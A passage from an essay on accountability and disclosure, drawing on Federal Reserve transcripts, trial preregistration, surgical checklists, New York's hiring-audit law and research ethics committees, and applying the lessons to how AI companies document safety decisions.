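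Researchers also distinguish process accountability, where people must justify how they reached a judgement, from outcome accountability, where they answer only for how it turned out. Most psychologists in the field have favoured process accountability, because bad luck can spoil a good decision and fear of blame can make people defensive.

Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga (2011) asked people to predict a quantity from several clues. Process accountability, which meant having to explain their reasoning, led to better predictions when each clue added its own share to the answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. It apparently pushed people towards a step-by-step method that suited only the simpler task. Many questions about AI risk look more like the harder task, because a model's skill at one step of making a weapon may matter only if it can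 also do the next.

Tetlock and others then compared accountability for reasoning with accountability for accuracy in a ten-month tournament in which more than a thousand people forecast world events. They randomly assigned forecasters to answer for one, the other, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered for reasoning, and their lead grew over time, but the reasoning group shared more useful knowledge with others. Answering for both gave some of each benefit.

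Forecasters in a tournament find out fairly soon whether they were right, which makes outcome accountability practical. A company judging the risk of a catastrophe usually doesn't find out that soon, but it could predict smaller things before a release, such as how often users will get past a safeguard in the first three months, and publish its score afterwards.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

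A natural experiment at the American central bank shows what happened when experienced officials learned that the public would read their discussions. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff erased the tapes afterward. In October 1993, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed under pressure from politicians that staff had typed up the tapes and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and then to publish new ones with a five-year delay.

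Researchers therefore have word-for-word records from when members thought no outsider would ever read them and from when they knew outsiders would. Greenspan had told Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", because members would no longer risk voicing half-formed ideas.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, analysed the transcripts with software that sorts text into topics by which words tend to occur together. After the change, meetings became more scripted, and members used more numbers and responded to each other less.

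The economy was changing over the same years, which alone could have altered what members talked about. So Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with longer-serving ones at the same meetings. Publication should affect newer members more because they have more of a reputation still to make.

They found both effects economists had predicted. In the meeting's discussion of the state of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, newer members used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics. In the later discussion of what to do, where members speak more spontaneously, the same people interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. The newer members had apparently prepared more and become more cautious about disagreeing.

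Hansen and colleagues tried to work out whether conformity or better preparation mattered more by measuring how much the topics one member raised came up later in what others said. Newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly over Greenspan. The researchers infer that newer members' contributions had become more informative, and that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity.

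That is reasonable, but the study measures attention, not accuracy. Colleagues may take up a newcomer's topic and still set the wrong interest rate, and the study does not test whether rate decisions improved. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, who first used this natural experiment, found in 2008 that members became less inclined to disagree with the chairman. Losing dissent may do more harm in a safety review than in a debate over interest rates. The FOMC can correct a mistake at its next meeting, but a review of a dangerous model may depend on one engineer saying that a test result looks wrong.

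### Registering outcomes in advance

Publishing a commitment differs from publishing a discussion because anyone can compare the commitment with what happened later. Clinical trials are a good example. Researchers usually measure many things in a trial, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of 20 unrelated measures, the chance that it appears to work on at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers who can choose their main measure after seeing the results will therefore often be able to report a benefit even when the drug is useless.

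Public registration closes this loophole by having researchers name their primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment, before publishing any results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at what happened as this became the norm, using 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance on the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, but all 25 published in 2000 or later were.

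In the earlier group, 17 of the 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) in the later group.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective older ones, which are harder to beat, but about the same share used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). Companies had contributed funds or medicines to nearly all the later trials, but industry support would be expected to increase the number of good results, not reduce it. Larger or better-run trials should have made real benefits easier to detect.

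The most persuasive detail is that in 12 of the 25 registered trials, researchers reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, about half of the trials could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate.

This is still a comparison of two periods. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed around 2000. Approvals of new heart drugs had been declining since about 1998, so researchers may have had fewer effective drugs to test. Registration probably explains a large part of the fall, but it may not explain all of it.

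Registering drug trials made it harder for researchers to present a failure as a success, which helps doctors avoid useless treatments even though it did not make any drug work better. A safety threshold that an AI company publishes before testing could likewise make it harder for the company to present a failed test as a pass, if the threshold is precise enough for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed it.

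Researchers can also break the commitment. Ben Goldacre and colleagues, in *COMPare* (2019), checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. Fifty-eight trials had discrepancies that called for a correction letter, and the journals published fewer than half of those letters, even though they had endorsed rules against such changes. But Goldacre's team could find the discrepancies only because the original outcomes were on file.

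### Procedures that exist mainly on paper

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation keeps a formal procedure but makes its real decisions without regard to it. John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced the idea in a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, job titles and procedures because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. Following this formal structure strictly would often interfere with the work, so organisations let their practice differ from it, avoid inspecting the work too closely and trust their staff to do it well.

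This can happen without anyone lying. The people who write the policy may believe in it, while those who do the work may rarely think about it.

American civil rights laws banned discrimination at work but said little about what employers had to do to comply. In a 1992 article, Lauren Edelman argued that employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which showed concern for the law whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted. In later work, she and her colleagues found that judges increasingly took such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped write the standard by which they were judged. Lawmakers who base AI rules on companies' own safety frameworks risk a similar result.

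Checking can become decoupled too. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power described how auditing spread into British hospitals, schools and universities in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors could rarely judge the work itself, so they often checked the organisation's system for controlling it. An auditor might confirm that a hospital had a procedure for recording errors without learning how many patients the errors had harmed. Anthropic's yearly outside review of its procedural compliance, described earlier, is similar.

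Power also described the opposite failure, colonisation, in which the audit changes the work but people start pursuing good audit results at the expense of the work's purpose. An AI developer could do this by tuning a model to pass the particular tests in its safety framework.

### One checklist, two results

The surgical safety checklist shows that the same procedure can accompany very different results. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which staff go through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They check, for example, the patient's identity and whether a sponge is missing.

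Alex Haynes and colleagues published the first multi-hospital study of the checklist in 2009. At eight hospitals in cities including Seattle, London and Manila, they followed about 3,700 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and about 4,000 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of complications in hospital fell from 11% to 7%.

Governments and hospitals adopted the checklist quickly. Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used it, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 100,000 procedures at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with a similar number in the three months after. The adjusted risk of death within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically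 significant. The results are compatible with anything from no fall in the odds of death to a fall of about a fifth, but not with a fall close to the halving in the first study.

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The Ontario researchers did not observe operations, but a study of a children's hospital in Houston suggests how far records can differ from practice. The hospital's records showed full compliance with the part of its checklist that staff complete before the first cut. Shauna Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations there and saw no team complete every item. On average, teams completed 4 of the 13 items.

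Decoupling may be only part of the explanation. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, and staff knew that researchers were studying them, so the checklist may have caused only some of the improvement. Ontario's patients also had a lower risk of death to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Three months may be too short for a surgical team to change its habits. The published compliance figures can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they were close to 100% and would have been the same whether or not patients were safer.

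### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires openness about software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have made information about the audit public and notified candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

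The audits compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to look for the audits as a job applicant might. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices in all, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city.

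Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can tell whether these numbers reflect mass disobedience. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than anything else or lets it overrule other conclusions, so it might cover only one of two employers that use identical software. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and no outsider can see how it weighs the output. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. A missing audit might mean that the employer uses no such tool, that it thinks it is exempt or that it is breaking the law. The public cannot tell which, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

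The audits that employers published were suspiciously good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it. Employers have good reason to withhold a bad audit, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs much more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. If employers hide their worst results, job applicants could think the tools are fairer than they would have thought if they had seen no audits at all.

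For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for every published audit, and found 116. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. More than half of the audits in this larger collection had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is less at odds with the earlier figure than it seems, because one audit can contain many ratios.

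The quality of the evidence was a bigger problem. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too little real data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator, so its results could not reveal anything about the tool. The results dashboard for another audit that relied on test data was entirely green.

The real data also had gaps, with some applicants' race or sex unknown in 83% of the audits. Suppose that 25 more people of unknown sex had applied in the example above, and that all of them were women. The women's impact ratio would be 0.64 if the tool rejected all 25 (40 of 125 women selected) and 1.04 if it selected them all (65 of 125). Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, and the share fell to 28% when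 they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others.

Auditors may also combine data from different jobs and employers, which can hide discrimination. For example, a tool might score applicants for two jobs, with 100 men and 100 women applying for each. If it selects 60 men and 40 women for one job, and 40 men and 60 women for the other, the combined impact ratio is a perfect 1, but in each job the less favoured sex has a ratio of 0.67. The danger appears to be real, since Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study showing that tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

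The rules are part of the problem. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city largely let auditors decide what access to the software they needed, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can therefore follow every rule and still learn little.

Enforcement was weak too. The city mostly waited for complaints, although applicants seldom know that a program has scored them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the first two years. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department responsible.

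The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. If all 17 were real, the department caught at most about 6% of the violations. According to the Comptroller, the department neither used its own workbook for such reviews nor consulted the city's technology office, though it could have.

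The department has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including that staff interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, the department also has more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and a new commissioner whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. Stronger enforcement should get more employers to publish audits, but by itself it won't make a badly designed audit informative.

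### What the successes had in common

The most useful disclosures were ones that could turn out badly for the people who made them. A registered trial can publicly fail on its primary outcome. By contrast, Ontario's compliance rates could hardly embarrass a hospital, and New York employers could withhold an embarrassing audit. For a safety framework, this suggests asking what result would have stopped the release and whether a reader could have known that beforehand.

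It also matters who controls the record and who decides which cases it covers. A trial registry keeps the original entry, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found New York employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. Employers could also decide for themselves that the law didn't apply to them, so nobody could calculate how many were breaking it. An AI company has similar freedom if it alone decides whether a new model version differs enough from the last to need new tests.

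Once documents are public, someone still has to check them and be able to tell a good result from a bad one. Goldacre's team and the Comptroller's staff both used public documents to find problems that the responsible bodies had missed or left alone. Neither could force a correction, and most of the journals' errors stayed in print. Publication does not give outsiders the time, skill or power to act on what they read.

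The Federal Reserve's experience is the main warning against publishing as much as possible. Newer members prepared more, but they also became less willing to disagree in front of a future audience, even one five years away. A company might keep more of the benefit by publishing its thresholds, evidence and final reasons while letting staff argue in private, perhaps with a protected way to record dissent. Nobody has tested that arrangement on AI release decisions. The cases here differ in field and in many other ways at once, so they give only a rough idea of which condition matters most.

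## How research ethics committees reach decisions

Most studies on human participants cannot start until a research ethics committee approves them. An AI company, by contrast, can publish how it decides without giving anyone else power over the decision. Regulations specify who must sit on an ethics committee, what it must consider and what records it must keep. It is much harder to find out what members say to each other and why they agree.

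### The steps of a review

A researcher first submits a protocol, a detailed plan of whom the study will recruit and what will happen to them. The application usually also includes the consent form, any advertisements for volunteers and evidence of the researchers' qualifications.

Staff check that the application is complete, and someone who knows the rules sorts the study by risk. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, explains the American system. Some research, such as anonymous surveys, is exempt. One experienced member can review certain studies that carry no more than minimal risk, roughly the risks of daily life or a routine medical examination. Riskier studies, including trials of experimental drugs, go to a meeting of most of the board's members, including at least one non-scientist.

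*Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*, by Kudaibergenova and Jain (2026), describes how one committee reviews applications. The chair assigns each application to one or more primary reviewers, who read it closely and summarise it at the meeting. They use a form that lists points to check, including whether the risks are as low as possible and reasonable given the expected benefits, and whether the consent form is clear. After a discussion, members vote to approve the study, approve it subject to changes, send it back for another full review or reject it.

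This committee received 138 applications over five years. It approved 76 outright, approved 59 subject to changes, sent 3 back and rejected none. A committee can protect people without rejecting anything if it gets researchers to fix their plans. But Kudaibergenova and Jain found that this committee's letters often omitted serious ethical problems, so its requests for changes are weak evidence that it caught the problems that mattered.

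After approval, researchers must report unexpected problems and ask permission to change the plan. American boards also review riskier studies at least once a year.

### A plan, not its execution

A research ethics committee judges the plan for a study. It reads the consent form and can check that the plan names a qualified investigator. It does not normally hear a doctor explain the study to a patient or see who conducts the study at the clinic. American boards have legal authority to send an observer, but they ordinarily review documents, and their yearly review relies largely on what the researchers report about themselves.

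A death in Texas in 2002 illustrates which problems a board can find by reviewing documents. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress on a GAO investigation, describes a 47-year-old man whose heart stopped during a trial of an antipsychotic drug, after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the board failed to make sure that participants were told about them. It could have found the omission by comparing two documents. The lead researcher also repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man with no licence to practise medicine in the United States, which no protocol would have mentioned.

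An AI company can test the finished model before deciding, which gives it an advantage over an ethics committee. But when the company approves safeguards that other staff have not yet switched on, it is in much the same position as the committee.

### How members persuade each other

For her book *Behind Closed Doors* (2011), the sociologist Laura Stark observed meetings of three American ethics boards for a year and interviewed board chairs across the country. Members often arrived with serious disagreements, but nearly every vote was unanimous.

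Stark (2012), in *The Curious Case of IRB Voting*, explains this by members' "warrants", her term for the grounds they gave for their opinions. Some cited facts, such as a published failure rate. Others drew on personal experience ("my father would not understand this form") or professional experience ("the people I studied reacted differently"). Once members had decided whose warrant was best, usually one based on professional experience, they adopted that person's opinion.

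This is a sensible way to use knowledge that only one member has, but it means that a ten-to-nothing vote does not represent ten independent judgements and so offers much less reassurance than Condorcet's theorem would imply. Stark told Inside Higher Ed that the consensus was genuine. Her interviewer pointed out that the strongest dissent she had observed was an abstention.

Some members of research ethics committees have more influence than others. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covered 38 studies from around the world, several of which found that scientists and doctors dominated discussion. Members from outside science mostly concentrated on the consent form and relied on the scientists for the rest. Readers can therefore learn little from a membership list about how much influence a layperson has.

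The other members also give much of their attention to consent forms. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study in which Charles Lidz and colleagues observed 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions review 104 protocols. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but in half of the reviews nobody compared the study's risks with its benefits. In 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, nobody discussed how to reduce that risk. Some members may have considered these things silently or in written comments, but the others cannot correct a judgement that nobody raises at the meeting.

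Members also judge the applicant. Stark found that they treated spelling mistakes as a sign that a researcher might be careless with doses or leave too much to students. Such mistakes may indicate carelessness, but a careless researcher can easily produce a neat application.

### Different committees, different answers

Stark also found that members compared each new protocol with ones their own board had handled before, which she calls local precedents. They rarely reasoned from the federal regulations. For example, a board that once had trouble with a study of prisoners may look for the same trouble in the next one, which a board without that experience may not think to do. When she gave 18 boards the same hypothetical study, on whether employers screen out former convicts differently by race, their responses varied widely.

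In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American research ethics boards and found repeated evidence that boards differed in how they applied the regulations and what they decided. Research conducted at several sites allows boards to be compared directly, because each site's board has traditionally reviewed the same protocol separately.

In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues published a striking example from an observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs primary care clinics. *Medical students as human subjects in educational research* reports what happened to a trial of online teaching modules at seven medical schools. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) followed a study of quality improvement through 14 institutional review boards.

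| Study | Exempt | Expedited review | Full board review | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' clinics (43 sites) | 1 | 10 | 31 | 1 |
| Teaching modules (7 sites) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Quality improvement (14 boards) | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

The sites also disagreed about consent. One of the seven medical schools wanted students to consent in writing as well as online, and 11 of the 14 sites in the quality improvement study required documented consent.

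### Whether inconsistency shows poor review

Boards may disagree because they have different values. *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?*, an article from Harvard Medical School's bioethics centre, points out that scholars argue at length about what counts as more than minimal risk, so it would be odd if boards all agreed. On this view, variation looks arbitrary mainly because boards keep their reasons private.

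Stark responds to the charge of inconsistency by arguing that a board can be consistent with its own past decisions. Two boards that treat the same study differently may each be treating it as they treated similar studies before, much as courts in two countries can each follow their own case law. Stark accepts that differences in time, staff and training, the usual explanation, partly explain the variation, but more resources would not make boards agree if each still reasoned from its own past cases.

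If Stark is right, a single board should at least treat similar studies alike, but *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* (2022), a trade press article, reports that decisions can be inconsistent even within one board. Stark gave a likely reason at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*. Boards mostly rely on members' memories for precedents, so those with high turnover tend to decide similar cases differently over time. Boards with low turnover are more consistent, but they become set in their habits and notice a narrower range of problems. Her argument therefore works best for stable boards, which may be the least prepared for a new kind of danger. Emmerich, in a joint review of Stark's book and *Ethical Imperialism*, adds that boards have considerable legal discretion but tend to settle into fixed positions and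 apply them to very different kinds of research.

A board can also be consistent with its past decisions and still be wrong, since it can make the same mistake for years. When a question has one right answer and boards disagree, some of them must be wrong. If the regulations required one particular level of review for the veterans' study, at least 12 of the 43 sites got it wrong. Green and colleagues had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, and if that was the correct level, 33 sites were wrong.

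Most of those mistakes would have wasted time rather than hurt anyone. More worryingly, the researchers report that 12 sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and that two insisted on them.

These comparisons show that boards disagree about how much scrutiny a safe study needs. They can't show how often boards stop dangerous studies, because the three studies the boards reviewed were all fairly harmless. Measuring that would require sending boards a dangerous study.

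### What the guidance leaves out

A trial that can't answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing, so boards are supposed to consider whether the science is sound. In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) looked at whether boards' manuals, checklists and templates help them do this. They searched the materials of 35 American non-profit institutions for keywords on 15 aspects of a trial's scientific merit.

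Of the institutions, 99% mentioned study design and 90% recruitment. Only 63% mentioned randomisation and 53% bias reduction, for example by keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the real treatment. Only 10% mentioned controlling for confounders, which are other differences between groups, such as age, whose effects can be mistaken for those of the treatment.

These figures are generous because a single relevant word was enough for credit, even if the document gave no advice. They may also understate what boards review, since a board can examine something its manual leaves out, and some institutions review the science separately. However, Shum and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which some board members admitted ignoring scientific merit and others said they did not feel qualified to judge it. The manuals give the least guidance on the technical questions where such members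 most need help. A safety framework has a similar gap if it requires a test but gives reviewers no way to judge whether that test could have found the danger.

### The government's fake study

Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO investigators tested the American system with invented companies, people and documents. Kutz's testimony describes three tests.

In the first, the investigators created a review board that consisted of a website, a mailbox and some fictitious officials. They registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) through an online form, and the department listed it in its public directory. They advertised it as "HHS approved" and promised "Fast Approval!" Five real companies enquired, and a sixth sent a protocol, asking the board to approve a new site for a trial that involved invasive surgery. The fake board could have let the surgery begin, and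 it would not have needed to register to do so, because the research was privately funded and involved no product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The investigators declined the work and destroyed the documents.

For the second test, they invented a medical device company and listed another mailbox as the site of its experiments on people. They applied for a federal assurance, a declaration an institution must file before receiving federal money for research on human participants, and named their own fake board as the reviewer. The department approved the application. The law required officials to consider whether the board was adequate, but the responsible office had three employees to handle about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month. Officials said they did not check whether the information was true and would not consider more checking worthwhile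 even with more staff.

In the third test, the investigators sent an application to three real independent boards, which are private and outside the organisation doing the research. They wrote a protocol for a device that surgeons would place inside women after an operation to help them heal. The device had no test history and matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators also included a forged medical licence and an invented CV.

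One board unanimously approved the protocol after holding a full meeting and asking for changes, mainly that the consent form use language a fifth-grader could read. In its minutes, the board described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device, and the board took this as proof that it needed no further risk assessment. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance. The protocol also mentioned animal studies, but the board never asked to see them.

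The second board did ask for the animal results, and its staff later called the protocol "awful" and "junk". A member of the third called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Both boards raised so many questions that the investigators withdrew. Yet none of the three boards questioned the forged licence or the CV.

One of the three boards approved the study, but the share of all boards that would have approved it could be anywhere from about 1% to 91% (a 95% confidence interval). The three boards were also not a random sample, because the investigators picked boards that asked for less paperwork at the start. The test does show that a board could complete every visible step, including a full meeting, requested changes and a recorded vote, and still approve a study that two others found alarming.

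The department argued that a fraud would probably come to light when the company applied for federal money. In *HHS also faulted in GAO investigation*, the head of the responsible office similarly said that it would be very hard for a fictitious organisation to win a competitive grant. That may be true, but the government had issued the assurance without anyone checking the form, and the assurance was useful even without a grant. The investigators displayed its number on their company's website, and representatives of one of the boards that turned them down said it had made the company more credible.

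The Scientist identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, which agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed. The department added notices to its website explaining that a board's registration does not mean the department has evaluated its competence.

### Who pays the reviewers

The study's sponsor, often a drug or device company, usually pays an independent board for its review. At the National Academies workshop, Stark said that commercial boards had received mixed assessments because the organisations that pay them want research to move quickly. The fee does not normally depend on approval, but a board that is slow or strict may not get the sponsor's next study. Coast advertised its speed and a "triple check" for quality.

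This matters more as these boards review a larger share of research. According to GAO, they reviewed 25% of the research on certain investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. The number of boards has also fallen, partly because private equity investors have bought and merged them.

There is limited evidence that payment distorts commercial boards' decisions. The two boards that rejected the fake study were also commercial. University boards have conflicts of interest too, since their institutions want grants and their members may be judging colleagues. Commercial boards also have reputations to protect, although Coast lost its reputation only because somebody tested it.

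The greater danger may be that sponsors can try another board after one refuses. Bart Stupak, the congressman whose subcommittee requested the investigation, told a hearing that the subcommittee wanted to know whether researchers were "IRB shopping", according to BioWorld. Suppose each board has an independent 80% chance of stopping a particular unsafe study. A sponsor who tries one board has a 20% chance of approval, but one who tries up to three has a chance of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The average board's catch rate therefore overstates the protection the whole system gives. Requiring sponsors to disclose earlier refusals would help, but the FDA withdrew a proposal along those lines in 2006.

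Since 2020, most federally supported studies conducted at more than one American site have had to use a single review board. This prevents boards from reaching contradictory decisions about the same study, but it also means that a second board can no longer catch what the first one missed.

### How open the deliberations are

*Ethical Review of Animal Research and the Standards of Procedural Justice* (Pietrzykowski, 2021) distinguishes openness to the parties, who need reasons to understand or challenge a decision, from openness to the public. Ethics committees are more open to the parties, sending researchers a decision letter but usually giving the public nothing. Stark told Inside Higher Ed that regulations make many meetings open to visitors but custom keeps them closed, and that visitors cannot watch the vote.

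American boards must keep minutes but seldom publish them. Even published minutes might not show who had doubts or whose experience settled the matter. The records that Stark studied presented the board as a single actor, and *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), a Times Higher Education review of her book, describes how members turn personal and sometimes idiosyncratic opinions into neutral prose.

Records can still expose a bad decision. Coast's minutes showed that it had relied on the supposed FDA clearance, which anyone could have checked. In Kyrgyzstan, Kudaibergenova and Jain found that the committee's files did not identify who filled 506 of the 991 places on review panels. They also found no lay members, although the committee's rules required them. They could discover this because the committee let them into its archive.

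*Ethics Outside the Box*, also from Harvard Medical School, argues that boards should publish their decisions, which would add little work because they already have to keep most of the records. It responds to the objection that publication would make boards less flexible by arguing that their current flexibility produces irrational variation. It adds that there is no evidence this variation reflects local values, since boards in the same area also disagree.

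Stark favours searchable collections of past decisions, which would let boards draw on more than their own members' memories and let researchers cite precedents from elsewhere. Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Toronto has built one for its own staff, and the University of Otago in New Zealand hosts a public one. These collections could make decisions more consistent but could also spread one board's mistake to many others.

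There is very little evidence on whether opening committees to outside scrutiny improves their decisions. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that members might prepare better and disagree less, and ethics committees already show little dissent when they vote. Observing meetings can't answer the question either, because committees choose whether to admit researchers. Six boards refused Stark before three agreed, and she concluded from interviews with other chairs that those three were unusually open.

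## Whether ethics committee review protects participants

Ethics committees exist to protect study participants, but nobody has measured how much harm they prevent. The United States established them by law in 1974, after the press revealed that government doctors studying syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, had for decades withheld treatment from Black men with the disease. Fernandez Lynch (2024), in *Defining and Advancing IRB Quality & Effectiveness*, points out that policy is usually made this way, with a scandal leading to a plausible remedy and data coming later, if at all. A new drug has to go through trials before doctors can prescribe it, but ethics committees have "never been subjected to efficacy testing". By the time researchers wanted to test them, the law required review of most risky studies, so there was no similar group of unreviewed studies for comparison.

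### What federal inspectors check

Two federal agencies, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) and the FDA, oversee American boards. OHRP, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, covers research that the department conducts or supports, and the FDA covers research on the drugs and devices it regulates. In January 2023, GAO reported that neither agency had assessed how well boards protect participants. Neither had a validated way of measuring it, although government bodies had recommended finding one since 1998.

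OHRP and the FDA inspect boards to see whether they follow the regulations. OHRP completed 88 inspections in the fiscal years 2010 to 2021, or about seven a year, so each year it inspected fewer than 1% of the boards it oversees. At that pace, it would take more than 200 years to visit each of the 1,600 or so organisations that run them. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year, which covered about 13% of the organisations it oversees.

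Both agencies use the number of studies a board reviews to help decide which boards to inspect, but GAO found that these numbers were unreliable. OHRP did not verify them. One organisation with eight boards had reported their combined total for each board, so each figure was eight times the average for those boards.

The FDA's formal letters to boards most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. These faults matter because without minutes nobody can find out why a board approved a study. But a board can keep thorough minutes of a careless discussion, and the board that approved GAO's fake device in 2009 recorded its mistake in its minutes. OHRP's findings sometimes concerned protection more directly. It cited boards for approving consent forms that did not adequately explain the risks, and for approving studies without enough information about those risks.

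In 52% of its routine inspections, OHRP found that the board had broken the rules, while the FDA put only 4% of its inspections in its most serious category. These figures don't show that the boards OHRP inspected were worse, because the two agencies used different thresholds and OHRP inspects more thoroughly. OHRP sends eight to ten people, who read the files of 30 to 50 studies and watch a meeting or two, whereas an FDA inspection samples up to three studies. Few boards faced restrictions as a result of an inspection. Over the 12 years, the FDA made eight boards stop some of their work, and OHRP imposed no restrictions.

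### What boards mean by quality

Boards seldom measure protection either. *Participant Protection Is IRB's Mission, but Difficult to Measure* (2022), a trade press article, describes a study in which Holly Fernandez Lynch and colleagues interviewed 20 board directors and 43 other people with a stake in ethics review, including investigators, patient advocates and research sponsors. The directors tended to define quality as whatever their institutions already measured, such as feedback from researchers and audits of internal processes, and were largely satisfied with that. When asked for the core elements of quality, they named staff qualifications, compliance and helping research proceed, but not participant protection or thoughtful review.

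Boards record things similar to what the directors described, although the directors may have thought protection too obvious to mention. Of 11 boards that GAO examined, nine collected performance data, mostly on workload, speed, researchers' satisfaction and compliance. Three tracked unexpected harms, rule-breaking by investigators or participants' complaints, and one surveyed participants about their experience. GAO chose these boards for variety, so the numbers don't describe boards in general.

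*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) examined 198 articles on ethics review. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of ethics boards' decisions, but none of those defined either term in a way that could be measured.

In 2001, APS Observer's *The IRB Review System* rejected the number of problems a board finds as a measure of its effectiveness and proposed comparing rates of harmful incidents over time. The number of problems found doesn't show what share the board catches, because it leaves out the ones missed, and a board could raise it by correcting commas in consent forms. Fernandez Lynch finds an "audit culture" among boards, similar to the one Power described in British hospitals and schools. She adds that a board is more likely to get into trouble for letting a bad study through than for blocking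 a good one. That gives boards a reason to be cautious, but also to produce paperwork that protects the board and its institution more than the participants.

### The Veterans Affairs records

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, has collected outcome data for years. More than 100 of its medical centres do research on people. Since 2010, its compliance officers have audited studies using standard forms. They aim to check every consent document each year and to audit about a third of the studies more fully.

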